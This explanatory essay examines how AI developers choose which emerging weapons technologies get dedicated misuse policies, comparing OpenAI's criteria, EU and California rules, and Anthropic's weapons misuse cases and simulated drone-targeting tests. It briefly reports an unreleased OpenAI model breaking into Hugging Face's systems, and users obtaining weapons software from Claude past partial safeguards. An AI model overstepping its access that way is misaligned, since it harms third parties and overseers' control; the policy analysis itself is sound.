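# How AI developers should decide which emerging technologies deserve their own misuse policy

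## What it means for a technology to have its own misuse policy

Companies that develop AI models publish rules on what customers may do with them. The rules on weapons are mostly broad and prohibit customers from developing weapons of any type. Developers go much further for a few hazards, most clearly biological weapons. They test new models for the ability to help make these weapons, run programs that detect requests for such help, and hire people who know the biology. A named category is a hazard that a developer singles out by name and gives its own rules, tests, detectors or staff. Most weapons technologies are not named categories, and developers have to decide which of the newer ones should be.

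The decision is hard because the purpose of a request is rarely clear from the request itself. Suppose a customer asks a model for code that lets eight drones share their positions by radio. A farming contractor might want the drones to divide a field between them, keep a safe distance apart and close the gap when one lands with a flat battery. An attacker could use the same code to make drones do this over an area they plan to attack, closing the gap when a defender brings one down. The two uses differ in what the drones carry and what the customer intends, and the request may mention neither.

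Technology of this sort is dual-use, meaning that it serves both civilian and harmful purposes. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in a job advertisement, *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026), that a crisp boundary is difficult to define across the field of conventional weapons because the same capabilities serve civilian engineering and weapons systems. Biology presents the same problem. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* states that the abilities that could lead to cures could also make biological weapons easier to create and use.

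The benefit of a refusal depends on uplift, which is how much more harm someone can do with an AI model than without it. If an attacker can copy drone code from a robotics course, refusing to write it inconveniences farmers who have a legitimate use for it and doesn't stop the attacker. Developers need a baseline to measure uplift, and OpenAI has one for biological and chemical weapons. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the middle of three risk tiers begins where a model gives a novice meaningful help towards a known threat, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The framework sets no baseline for drone software, and without one a developer can only guess how much uplift its model provides.

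### Where a developer can name a hazard

A developer can single out a hazard in several places, and it may use only some of them. The drone request passes through all of these places.

The usage policy is the published rulebook for customers. A developer can name a hazard there in one sentence, which gives it grounds to act against an account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, allows the company to warn a customer, slow down or limit the service, or end it. Much of a usage policy consists of general bans, which forbid a purpose or effect without listing the technologies that could achieve it. A general ban on weapons development already forbids the attacker's version of the drone request and permits the farmer's, but its wording alone doesn't provide a way to tell the two apart.

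The next layer is model training, where developers train a model to refuse some requests, answer others in part, and ask about the purpose of others. To name a hazard at this layer, the developer has to work out what a good answer looks like in that field and teach it with examples. A model that has learned only that weapons are forbidden may well fail to flag a request about eight drones sharing positions.

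A classifier is a separate program that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks those of a given kind. Someone must first define that kind, then set the confidence threshold at which the program acts. In its advertisement, Anthropic asked for experience with precision and recall in rare, high-consequence categories. Recall is the share of dangerous requests that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are right. High precision is very hard to achieve when dangerous requests are rare. If ten of a million requests about drone software come from attackers, a classifier that catches nine of them and wrongly flags one per cent of the rest will raise about ten thousand alarms, of which nine are right. Developers can reduce this problem by using several detectors in sequence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August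 2026) describes such a chain for monitoring the company's own models in training and testing, in which simple detectors run constantly and pass anything suspicious to slower and more expensive automated investigators.

Ability tests measure what a model could do if someone misused it. A test for the drone case would compare people attempting a coordination task with and without the model, or give the model the whole task and have engineers grade the result. OpenAI runs large sets of automated tests before release and treats the scores as proxies. Low scores on some tests can rule out a dangerous level of ability, but high scores do not establish it. The company adds expert probing and outside evaluations before it decides. It also treats the ability found in a single round of testing as a lower bound on what users may later get from the model.

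Test results matter most when a rule depends on them. AI developers set such rules in safety frameworks, which state what dangerous abilities they measure and what they do when a model reaches them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra was the company's first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which led to stronger safeguards. OpenAI has no threshold for drone abilities, so none could trigger these requirements today.

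Specialist staff are another layer, and an informative one, because a company has to name a hazard before it can recruit for it. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) reported in March on an Anthropic post for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, and a similar job at OpenAI. Axios' *Help wanted* later counted 32 openings at Anthropic for preventing misuse, including one for an analyst of radiological and nuclear harms. A company spokesperson told Axios that the titles name the exact harm to attract the right candidates. The conventional weapons post, advertised in August, is much broader. Its holder writes the policy, builds the threat models and tests, works with engineers on detectors and handles the difficult cases. The job covers every class of weapon up to systems that choose and engage targets without human authorisation, so drone swarms would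 be only one of many responsibilities.

Vetted access, finally, gives approved customers looser safeguards. It makes sense only where a safeguard already interferes with legitimate work, so a vetted access programme is a fair sign that the developer has a working detector. Anthropic mentions two such programmes, for cybersecurity and for the life sciences. OpenAI grants partners exceptions case by case and requires its own review of any national security use. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, OpenAI has already been working on voice control for drone swarms in a US military trial.

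### Banned in the text, absent from the tests

Developers have some of these layers without the others more often than an outsider would expect. For example, a developer may ban a hazard in its usage policy but have no test, threshold or detector for it.

Nuclear weapons show that a developer can ban a use without publishing a measure of when a model has become dangerous. OpenAI forbids customers to develop nuclear weapons, but in April 2025 it placed nuclear and radiological risk among its "Research Categories", areas that did not meet its criteria for full tracking and for which it was still developing threat models and tests. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 includes nuclear weapons under the heading of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. However, the company builds its safeguards principally against biological and chemical threats, and none of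 the three CBRN tiers mentions a nuclear or radiological weapon. OpenAI gives respectable reasons for treating nuclear risk differently: much of the knowledge is classified, fissile material is hard to get, and nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

OpenAI has moved manipulation of public opinion between layers. In 2025 it took persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework and left it to the Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), its ban on political campaigning, and its investigations of misuse. A year later harmful manipulation was one of the four risks in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. That document exists to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) published it, the company explained that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its own approach. OpenAI also calls its work on manipulation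 exploratory and expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing beforehand. A developer may therefore leave out a test deliberately, because it has concluded that another layer suits the hazard better.

The published record on conventional weapons is thinner. OpenAI's usage policy bans them, but its framework has no tier for them. The framework's definition of severe harm could cover them, since it includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and a large enough drone attack could exceed either threshold. Although the definition isn't limited to particular technologies, the framework lists only four risks under it.

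Published documents understate what developers do, by an unknown amount. Anthropic mentions real-time safeguards "in select domains" but does not list those domains in its policy. Anthropic may well already be running detectors for some conventional weapons, and the August advertisement shows that the company wants more.

### What developers name today

Anthropic's current usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) cites weapons development among the patterns of misuse the company had observed in the previous year. OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. The table compares both policies with OpenAI's two safety frameworks, leaving out hazards unrelated to weapons or large-scale attacks, such as fraud and child abuse.

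| Document | Type | Hazards named |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Usage policy | Weapons in general; explosives; CBRN weapons; arming of drones and other unmanned platforms; attacks on computer systems and critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Usage policy | Conventional weapons; CBRN weapons and explosives; malicious cyber activity |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Safety framework | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement. Under research: nuclear and radiological, and four kinds of risky behaviour by models |
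| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Safety framework | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control |

The usage policies are broader than the frameworks, as one would expect, since writing a prohibition takes less work than setting a threshold and developing tests for it. The Preparedness Framework is the oldest of the four documents. It is also the most likely to change soon, since OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework to suit more capable models.

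Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has focused since its first version in 2023 on weapons of mass casualty and on AI systems that act or do research on their own. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI each published or revised a comparable framework in 2025. All four covered cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but none had a threshold for conventional arms.

The wider field looks much the same. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Its chapters on malicious use cover criminal content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks, but it has no chapter on conventional weapons. This omission is weak evidence that experts think conventional weapons unimportant, because the editors had limited the report to risks that arise at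 the frontier of AI ability, and a drone attack doesn't require a frontier model.

### Three technologies without a category

Drone swarms, counter-satellite systems and directed energy appear by name in neither of the two usage policies nor in OpenAI's two frameworks.

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, each adjusting its course or task to what the others are doing, so a hundred drones that each have their own pilot are not a swarm.

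A counter-satellite system destroys, disables, jams or deceives a satellite or its links. The term covers both a missile launched at a satellite and a radio transmitter on the ground that drowns out a satellite's signal.

Directed-energy weapons, mainly lasers and high-power microwaves, do damage with a beam. Lasers burn or blind their targets, while microwaves disrupt or destroy electronics.

Existing rules already partly cover drone swarms, satellite jamming and powerful lasers. Anthropic's clause on arming drones covers an armed swarm, and its ban on disrupting telecommunication networks would cover much satellite jamming. Its policy mentions powerful lasers, but as equipment that needs a human supervisor and independent safety limits. A customer who wants any of the three as a weapon is therefore already breaking both Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules. The three technologies still lack the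 other parts of a dedicated misuse policy, which are tests of what a model can contribute, purpose-built detectors, and a threshold that forces a decision.

What, then, should move a technology out of the general ban and into a category of its own? There are five main answers.

1. A developer should publish its criteria in advance and open a category only for a technology that meets them.
2. Evidence should decide, in the form of misuse that developers have caught and abilities that they have measured in their models.
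3. Developers should rely on general bans like those in some weapons conventions, which also cover inventions that nobody has thought of yet.
4. Developers should follow the export-control lists that governments already maintain, with legal force and technical specialists behind them.
5. Policies should name kinds of work, as lists of dual-use research do with experiments, and leave the names of technologies out.

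## The view that a technology should pass a written test first

A developer that uses a written test publishes the conditions for a named category before it looks at any particular technology. Anyone who then wants to add drone swarms, or to drop a hazard already on the list, has to argue about those conditions. The clearest published example is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which sets five criteria that a danger must meet to receive the company's full set of tests and safeguards.

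### OpenAI's five criteria

The criteria apply to abilities of the most advanced AI models, such as the ability to help with laboratory biology. OpenAI defines them as follows.

1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm in that area.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can "construct or adopt" tests of ability whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
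3. Severe: the area contains a plausible threat model (an account of who could do harm and how) that would end in severe harm.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or the harm becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

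OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company set the bar this high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Its other safeguards are meant to deal with many of the harms below that bar.

Biological weapons pass the test fairly easily. In the pathway to harm, a model gives a novice help that would otherwise have to come from an expert. OpenAI can measure that help with tests written by specialists, which cover the process from the first idea for a weapon to its release. The company expects that a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones could kill millions, and that society would have few defences against it.

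The net new criterion depends heavily on how the outcome is described. Criminals could break into a hospital's network in 2021, so such a break-in isn't net new, but one untrained person breaking into hundreds of hospitals in a night probably is. Both descriptions could fit the same AI model, and whoever drafts the threat model chooses between them.

An ability that meets all five criteria becomes a Tracked Category. OpenAI sets thresholds for it, measures each major new model against them, and prepares safeguards before a model crosses one. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A Research Category is closer to a waiting list, for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but fail at least one criterion. It lacks the tests and thresholds of a Tracked Category, but OpenAI undertakes to develop the threat models, work on ways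 to measure the ability, and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's safety leaders, periodically reviews the findings and can recommend a change.

### What the 2026 revision has changed so far

OpenAI decided to rewrite the framework in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and another, Astra, seemed to be reaching the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the document dated from 2023, and models were now approaching thresholds that its writers had only imagined.

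The changes OpenAI described that month concern how it trains its own models. Automated monitors cover more of the training, researchers must show stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended, and the computers that run risky work are more isolated from the internet. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* added a longer-term goal of writing a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risk, before continuing a major training run. The company was still working on a framework to codify the practice. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged the safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to release.

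None of this introduces a new way of choosing categories. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model on 17 November, still assesses it under the three Tracked Categories of 2025. The five criteria therefore appear to remain in force, although the document that contains them is being phased out.

### Two decisions under the test

The first version of the framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion, and it tracked nuclear and radiological weapons together with biological and chemical ones. Persuasion and nuclear and radiological weapons lost that status in April 2025, in different ways.

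A nuclear weapon could clearly cause severe harm, but OpenAI makes nuclear and radiological risk a Research Category. It doesn't publish a verdict on each criterion, though its reasons fit two of them. Classified knowledge makes the risk harder to measure, and the scarcity of fissile material makes the causal pathway less plausible. The company still builds safeguards against requests for help with building weapons and tests how well its models refuse them. If the danger grows, it plans to strengthen the safeguards in consultation with the US government.

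These reasons apply much better to a nuclear bomb than to a radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive material and needs no fissile core. OpenAI treats the radiological risk as related but distinct, and prioritises the nuclear one because it expects the harm to be greater. Yet it reached a single verdict on both. A developer that applies such a test first has to decide how finely to divide the hazards. If a category is too broad, the developer may stop tracking one hazard because of obstacles that apply mainly to another.

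Persuasion is the harder case to defend. OpenAI had been measuring it, and Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that recent models had already risen to "medium" risk. Under the old rules, OpenAI would not release a model that presented more than a medium risk (Fortune, 2025), so a further rise could have delayed a launch.

OpenAI gave a different reason, arguing that many of the problems of AI persuasion need solutions at the level of society and that the risks don't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that society has to deal with much of the problem but was unconvinced by the conclusion. He pointed to the Critical threshold in the 2023 version, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such a model could surely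 contribute to severe harm, and OpenAI's definition of a Research Category requires only that. On that reading, persuasion should have been a Research Category alongside nuclear risk, and OpenAI's published reasons don't explain why it wasn't.

OpenAI published the criteria and the decisions in the same document, which weakens both cases as evidence for the test. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI used the test to reach the decisions or wrote the test with the decisions in mind.

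### Two tests from lawmakers

OpenAI brought persuasion back within about a year, as harmful manipulation, in the document it wrote to satisfy European and Californian law. The rules behind that document also contain written tests, but these tests are structured quite differently.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security lists four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's governance framework has the same four headings. Signatories don't have to decide whether manipulation is severe enough to assess, because the code already lists it.

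The code also requires signatories to look for further risks. They start from five broad areas, namely public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and list what their model might do in each. They then examine the nature of each risk. Three characteristics are essential. The risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. Six more characteristics contribute to the judgement without being required:

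- the risk grows with the model's abilities;
- it grows with the number of people who use the model;
- it can materialise faster than anyone can respond;
- it can set off or compound other risks;
- its effects are hard or impossible to reverse;
- a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

OpenAI's test requires the harm to be either fast or irreversible, whereas the code treats speed and irreversibility only as contributing factors. Measurability is not on either of the code's lists.

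As enacted in September 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The law excludes risk from information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, an exclusion that partly serves the same purpose as OpenAI's net new criterion.

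| Test | Size of harm | How a hazard qualifies | Can an unlisted hazard qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Meets all five criteria | Yes, if OpenAI can measure it |
| EU code, July 2025 | No figure | Is one of four specified risks, or has three essential characteristics, with six others to weigh | Yes |
| SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion, in one incident | Reaches that figure in one of three listed ways | No |

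A low threshold for harm does little for emerging technologies if nothing new can be added to the list of risks it covers. California's threshold is far lower than OpenAI's, by a factor of more than a hundred for financial damage, but its list is closed. Suppose a model helps someone build a new type of weapon and the attack kills 200 people. If the weapon isn't chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and a person directed the attack, the case falls outside California's definition however many people die. OpenAI adopted California's figures for its governance framework without writing the three routes into its general definition of systemic risk, but it still limited itself to four risks.

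### The case for a written test

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best evidence that a written rule can make a developer predictable. In April 2025 OpenAI described what a model with Critical cyber abilities would be able to do, and tied extra safeguards to that level. Sixteen months later, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, a conclusion it had come to the day before. OpenAI then extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools and held back a significant part of the work on the model until it could meet stricter security rules. Because the rule was already written, staff didn't have to decide under the pressure of a coming launch whether strong hacking ability was a reason to slow down.

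In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. The framework also called for a halt to further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In practice OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and let some of the work on Astra continue under the new security rules. More important for emerging weapons, the episode tested a threshold within an existing category. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI has not used the five criteria to add a Tracked Category since publishing them.

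A written test also limits how many technologies staff must work on. Every Tracked Category needs a threat model, a set of evaluations, safeguards and a review by the Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI has to repeat much of this as its models improve. A company that opened a category for each worrying technology would soon have many poorly developed ones, and its biology specialists might spend their time on lesser risks such as hobby lasers. Demanding criteria let a developer explain why it declined a category and point to the general ban and ordinary safeguards that still apply.

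Written criteria also guard against fashion. A war or a widely shared video can make one weapon look urgent for a few months, and staff who propose a category then will easily find support. Under the criteria, they have to answer the same questions as everyone else, including what the model adds and whether the attack in the video needed a model at all. The criteria also protect categories for hazards that no longer attract attention. A manager who wants to close an expensive category after three quiet years should have to identify the criterion it no longer meets.

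A written test works only if the developer writes it before the case arises and doesn't change it while deciding. OpenAI did neither with persuasion. Publishing the criteria still had some value, because Mowshowitz could compare the decision with them and argue that it didn't follow. If OpenAI had dropped persuasion without stating its grounds, critics could only have complained about the result.

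### What the criteria may keep out

The measurability criterion could exclude a hazard because nobody has studied it. A developer pays for tests when a hazard has a category, but under this rule a hazard gets a category only if the developer has tests or can make them. An unfamiliar weapon could go without a category for years even though nobody had judged it safe. OpenAI seemed more alert to this in 2023, when its framework included a process for identifying unknown risks. The 2025 version has four main activities: deciding where to focus, measuring abilities, building safeguards and earning trust. The search for unknown risks may well happen within the first, but it is no longer a separate element.

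Defenders of the criterion can answer that a category without measurement would achieve little, because a threshold that nobody can measure never forces a decision, and refusals and usage rules can operate without a threshold. OpenAI's wording is also less strict than it first appears, because the company only has to be able to construct a test. OpenAI also accepts indirect measurement. For its biological and chemical category, it prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as indicators for the whole category, so it tracks chemical weapons partly by proxy. A developer could treat a new weapon the same way if the skills involved were close to something it already measures.

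The waiting list is meant to solve this circular problem, because OpenAI commits to developing the missing tests for the hazards on it. The results so far are discouraging. More than a year after adding nuclear risk to the list, OpenAI still planned to "continue to research and develop threat models" for it. Classified knowledge may explain the delay, and that obstacle wouldn't apply to most drone or laser technology. Still, a hazard can stay on the list indefinitely, because OpenAI sets no deadline for moving it up or removing it.

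OpenAI also handles doubt inconsistently. When applying an existing category, it sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out, even without direct evidence, as it did at first with Astra. But when OpenAI decides whether to add a category, doubt about whether the hazard can be measured counts against adding it. A developer could make the two decisions more consistent by requiring a serious attempt at measurement before anyone may reject a hazard as unmeasurable.

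Another worry is that the severity criterion could miss attacks that are individually small. A hundred attacks that each kill 20 people kill 2,000 in all, but no single one comes near to "thousands". Cheap weapons that many people can use are likely to cause harm in this way. SB 53 excludes such harm because it counts only single incidents. OpenAI's 2025 definition doesn't have the single-incident wording, and in practice OpenAI already considers the number of attacks. Its High threshold for cybersecurity is based on the fear that models will automate and multiply existing kinds of attack, and its High threshold for biology on the fear that terror events will become more likely and more frequent. A developer could apply the severity criterion to conventional weapons in the same way, by adding up the attacks that a model makes possible.

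Harm that builds up over a hundred attacks would then arguably fail the fifth criterion. Governments and developers have time to respond after the tenth attack, so the harm is neither instantaneous nor beyond remedy. That is a fair reason to give it lower priority than a pandemic, but a weaker reason to give it no category, since the response would come too late for the people killed in the first ten attacks. OpenAI would reply that other safeguards cover smaller harms, and a usage rule and an ordinary classifier may indeed be enough for many of them. Lowering the bar to 50 deaths would also admit far more hazards and create the thin categories that a test is supposed to prevent.

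Finally, an all-or-nothing test is sensitive to assessors' mistakes. If assessors judge each of the five criteria correctly nine times in ten, with independent errors, a hazard that truly meets all five will pass with a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. They will therefore reject about two in five of the hazards they ought to admit. A hazard that truly meets only three will pass with a probability of 0.9³ × 0.1², which is less than 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real errors would tend to go together, but any test that rejects a hazard for failing a single criterion has this imbalance. Such a test suits a developer that worries more about creating unnecessary categories than about missing ones it needs.

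Weighing the criteria against each other would admit more of the technologies that deserve their own policy. A very high score on severity could make up for poor measurement, as it might have done for nuclear weapons. But weighing also leaves more to discretion, since two honest assessors can give the same facts different weights, and a company under commercial pressure can choose the weights that suit it. This is a good objection, but OpenAI is not well placed to make it, because its criteria are part of what it calls a "holistic risk assessment". It also reserves the choice of whether to track a real risk at all, so who applies the test matters as much as its wording.

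The EU code offers a way between the two by setting a few conditions that every risk must meet and a longer list of considerations to weigh. A developer could adapt this by requiring plausibility and severity, weighing the other three criteria, and giving written reasons for each decision. There would then be a strong case for giving nuclear weapons their own category if the developer accepted the causal pathway as plausible. Whether persuasion qualified would still depend on what counts as severe.

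## The view that observed misuse and measured ability should decide

Anthropic's published account of its work on conventional weapons starts with what users did and doesn't rely on a severity threshold. Its investigators caught people using Claude to write weapons software, and its researchers measured how well several models could do that kind of work. By November 2026 the company had also added drones to its usage policy, introduced new classifiers and advertised for a specialist. On this view, the general ban is enough until a developer has caught people misusing a model for a particular technology, or has test results suggesting that a model could substantially help them do so. The technology should then get its own category.

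This approach can cover hazards that a demanding written test excludes. OpenAI's criteria, for example, require a scale of harm that few attacks with conventional weapons approach. Anthropic's investigators could act against a team writing software for armed drones without first estimating how many people the drones might kill.

### How the weapons clause grew

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which took effect on 15 September 2023, covered weapons in a single line within a list of illegal or highly regulated goods and services. It prohibited customers from designing, marketing, helping distribute or using weapons, explosives, dangerous materials or other systems designed to harm or kill people. In the version of 6 June 2024, Anthropic named weapons in a section heading and also prohibited producing and modifying them, but the wording stayed general.

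By September 2025 the clause named particular weapons. The copy in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), a page from a service that tracks such documents, bans making high-yield explosives or CBRN weapons and modifying them to evade detection or medical countermeasures. It also covers methods of delivering a weapon. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), the post announcing that version, explained the changes to the rules on cyberattacks, political content and law enforcement but gave no reason for the new weapons wording. For the cyberattack changes, it cited a March 2025 report on misuse. So Anthropic was already revising one part of its policy in response to cases of misuse when it rewrote the weapons clause.

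The latest version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to its policy page. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, confirms the date and counts it as the fifth version. The policy now has a separate weapons section with six prohibitions. One covers software and components for testing or operating weapons, including "targeting, fire control, or engagement". Another covers putting weapons on drones, vehicles or any other unmanned or autonomous platform. The policy still does not name directed energy or counter-satellite systems.

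Anthropic gave its reasons when it published the text in October. Most of the changes were meant to clarify existing rules, with new examples for the longer, more independent work that Claude now does. The company also cited weapons misuse. *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), a Chinese news item from 凤凰网 based on coverage in The Verge, gives more detail, mentioning several attempts to develop guidance or control software for weapons.

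### Four weapons projects

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the cases behind the change and covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) identified weapons as the new category among the report's seven areas of harm. Four of the six weapons cases involve people building weapons or software for them. The other two involve buying goods for Russian defence customers and gathering information on a directed-energy weapon.

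The project in Yemen got furthest. A cell in the north of the country was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile intended to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. According to Anthropic, the cell used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in place of human software engineers. It ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing the guidance code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The cell test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude Code within hours to work out why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon.

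A small, probably freelance team in Russia tried to build a swarm of explosive drones that would fly into their targets. Claude helped with the software that lets the drones share information and keep coordinating after a fault. This is much the same as the farming contractor's request for eight drones that close the gap when one lands. But the Russian design also included an onboard model that could select targets, including people, and trigger the explosive without asking a human. The team started in mid-May 2026, ran its code in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic reports no flight. Anthropic could not verify the team's claim that it had funding from the Russian defence ministry and two other state bodies.

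One of the two Chinese projects was for a weapon that intercepts torpedoes. The user drafted a technical proposal of more than 200 pages and a specification for the fire control system, which aims and times the weapon's response. After each draft, the user had Claude criticise the proposal as a hostile expert reviewer, then revised it. The user also built parts of the control software and a plan for testing them. Anthropic believes that the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer and wanted to win over the navy, but it could not identify the organisation. When Anthropic closed the account, the project had produced documents and some software.

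The other Chinese user built about 16 software modules for jamming and attacking an opponent's air defences. The software estimated what enemy radars could detect, ranked targets by value and vulnerability, and assigned jamming aircraft to them over several days. The user produced 12 versions and, partway through, changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic links this user to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. It doesn't report anyone using the software in an operation.

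These cases are good evidence of intent but much weaker evidence of uplift. In all four, the users already had expertise and access to the hardware, and Claude saved them time and labour. It is unknown how far they would have got without it. The cases also provide little evidence about lone attackers or novices, the main concern behind many of the biology safeguards.

### What the simulated drone tests measured

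On the day it released the cases, Anthropic also published tests of its models in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). Some tests involved finding people from photographs and social media posts. In three others, models had to write software to fly a drone into a vehicle, drop a payload on a target, or reach a destination when satellite navigation was unreliable.

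The tests all used broadly the same method. A model received a written brief, basic programming tools and a simulated four-rotor drone. The simulation included wind and imperfect sensors. The model wrote flight software, launched the drone, and received the result with a flight log and camera images, much as a human engineer would. It could then change the code and try again, with 12 launches in most tests and 15 in the payload test. Conditions varied slightly with each launch so that the model couldn't memorise a solution.

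The vehicle test began with the drone already in the air, 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle on a road. The testers marked the vehicle in the first camera image, and the software then had 90 seconds to follow and hit it. The nine settings differed in how the vehicle moved, how visible it was and what stood around it. Each model had five trials of 12 launches in each setting, for a total of 540 launches. Claude Opus 5 hit the vehicle in 20 per cent of its launches, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, hit it in 1.6 per cent. Kimi K3 was the newest open-weights model in the tests, meaning that anybody can download and run it.

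| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a vehicle, all nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Hit a parked, highly visible vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Hit a vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Payload on a still target | Nearly 100% | 92% | Nearly 100% | 83% | 92% |
| Payload on a moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | Under 50% |
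| Payload on a weaving target in gusts | 28% | 4% | 7% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

All the models except Kimi K3 are Anthropic's. The drone carried three payloads on each payload flight, and the table shows the share of flights on which the median miss was within five metres.

The 20 per cent figure is an average over settings that varied widely in difficulty. About 48 of Opus 5's roughly 108 hits were on the parked, highly visible vehicle. Only Opus 5 hit the vehicle when it was a drab colour, and it did so on 8 per cent of launches. No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys. The researchers could have raised or lowered the average by choosing a different mix of settings, so it isn't an estimate of how often the software would hit a real vehicle.

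In the navigation test, every model except Sonnet 5 reached its destination when the satellite signal was clean. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 still got within five metres of the destination on about a third of its flights. Kimi K3 ended up more than a hundred metres away in every setting with interference.

One reason to run tests like these is that a model's other abilities don't predict the results very well. The two Mythos models were much better than Opus 5 at working out where a photograph had been taken, with median errors of 37 and 47 kilometres compared with 181 for Opus 5, yet Opus 5 beat both at hitting vehicles. Anthropic attributes this largely to how Opus 5 worked. It made smaller changes between launches, used more advanced methods earlier, and wrote a small simulation to test its code before using up a launch. A developer that tested only the model it considered most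 capable could easily have underestimated the risk from another.

The tests have serious limits, some of which could make the scores too high and others too low. Anthropic acknowledges that it ran every test in simulation, with graphics far simpler than a real camera image, and that it did not measure uplift directly. A weapon that has to work on a battlefield still needs trials with hardware. But the models worked without the internet or a human partner, and some real drones carry better cameras or separate equipment for tracking a target. Anthropic therefore treats the scores as a lower bound. That seems reasonable for the software but is harder to accept for a complete weapon, since the builders still need materials, a means of manufacture and somewhere to test it.

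In reply to the complaint about simulation, Anthropic says it uses the misuse cases to prove that the threat exists and the tests to measure how quickly models are improving. The tests can measure this because weaker models fail where stronger ones succeed and the hardest settings leave room for progress.

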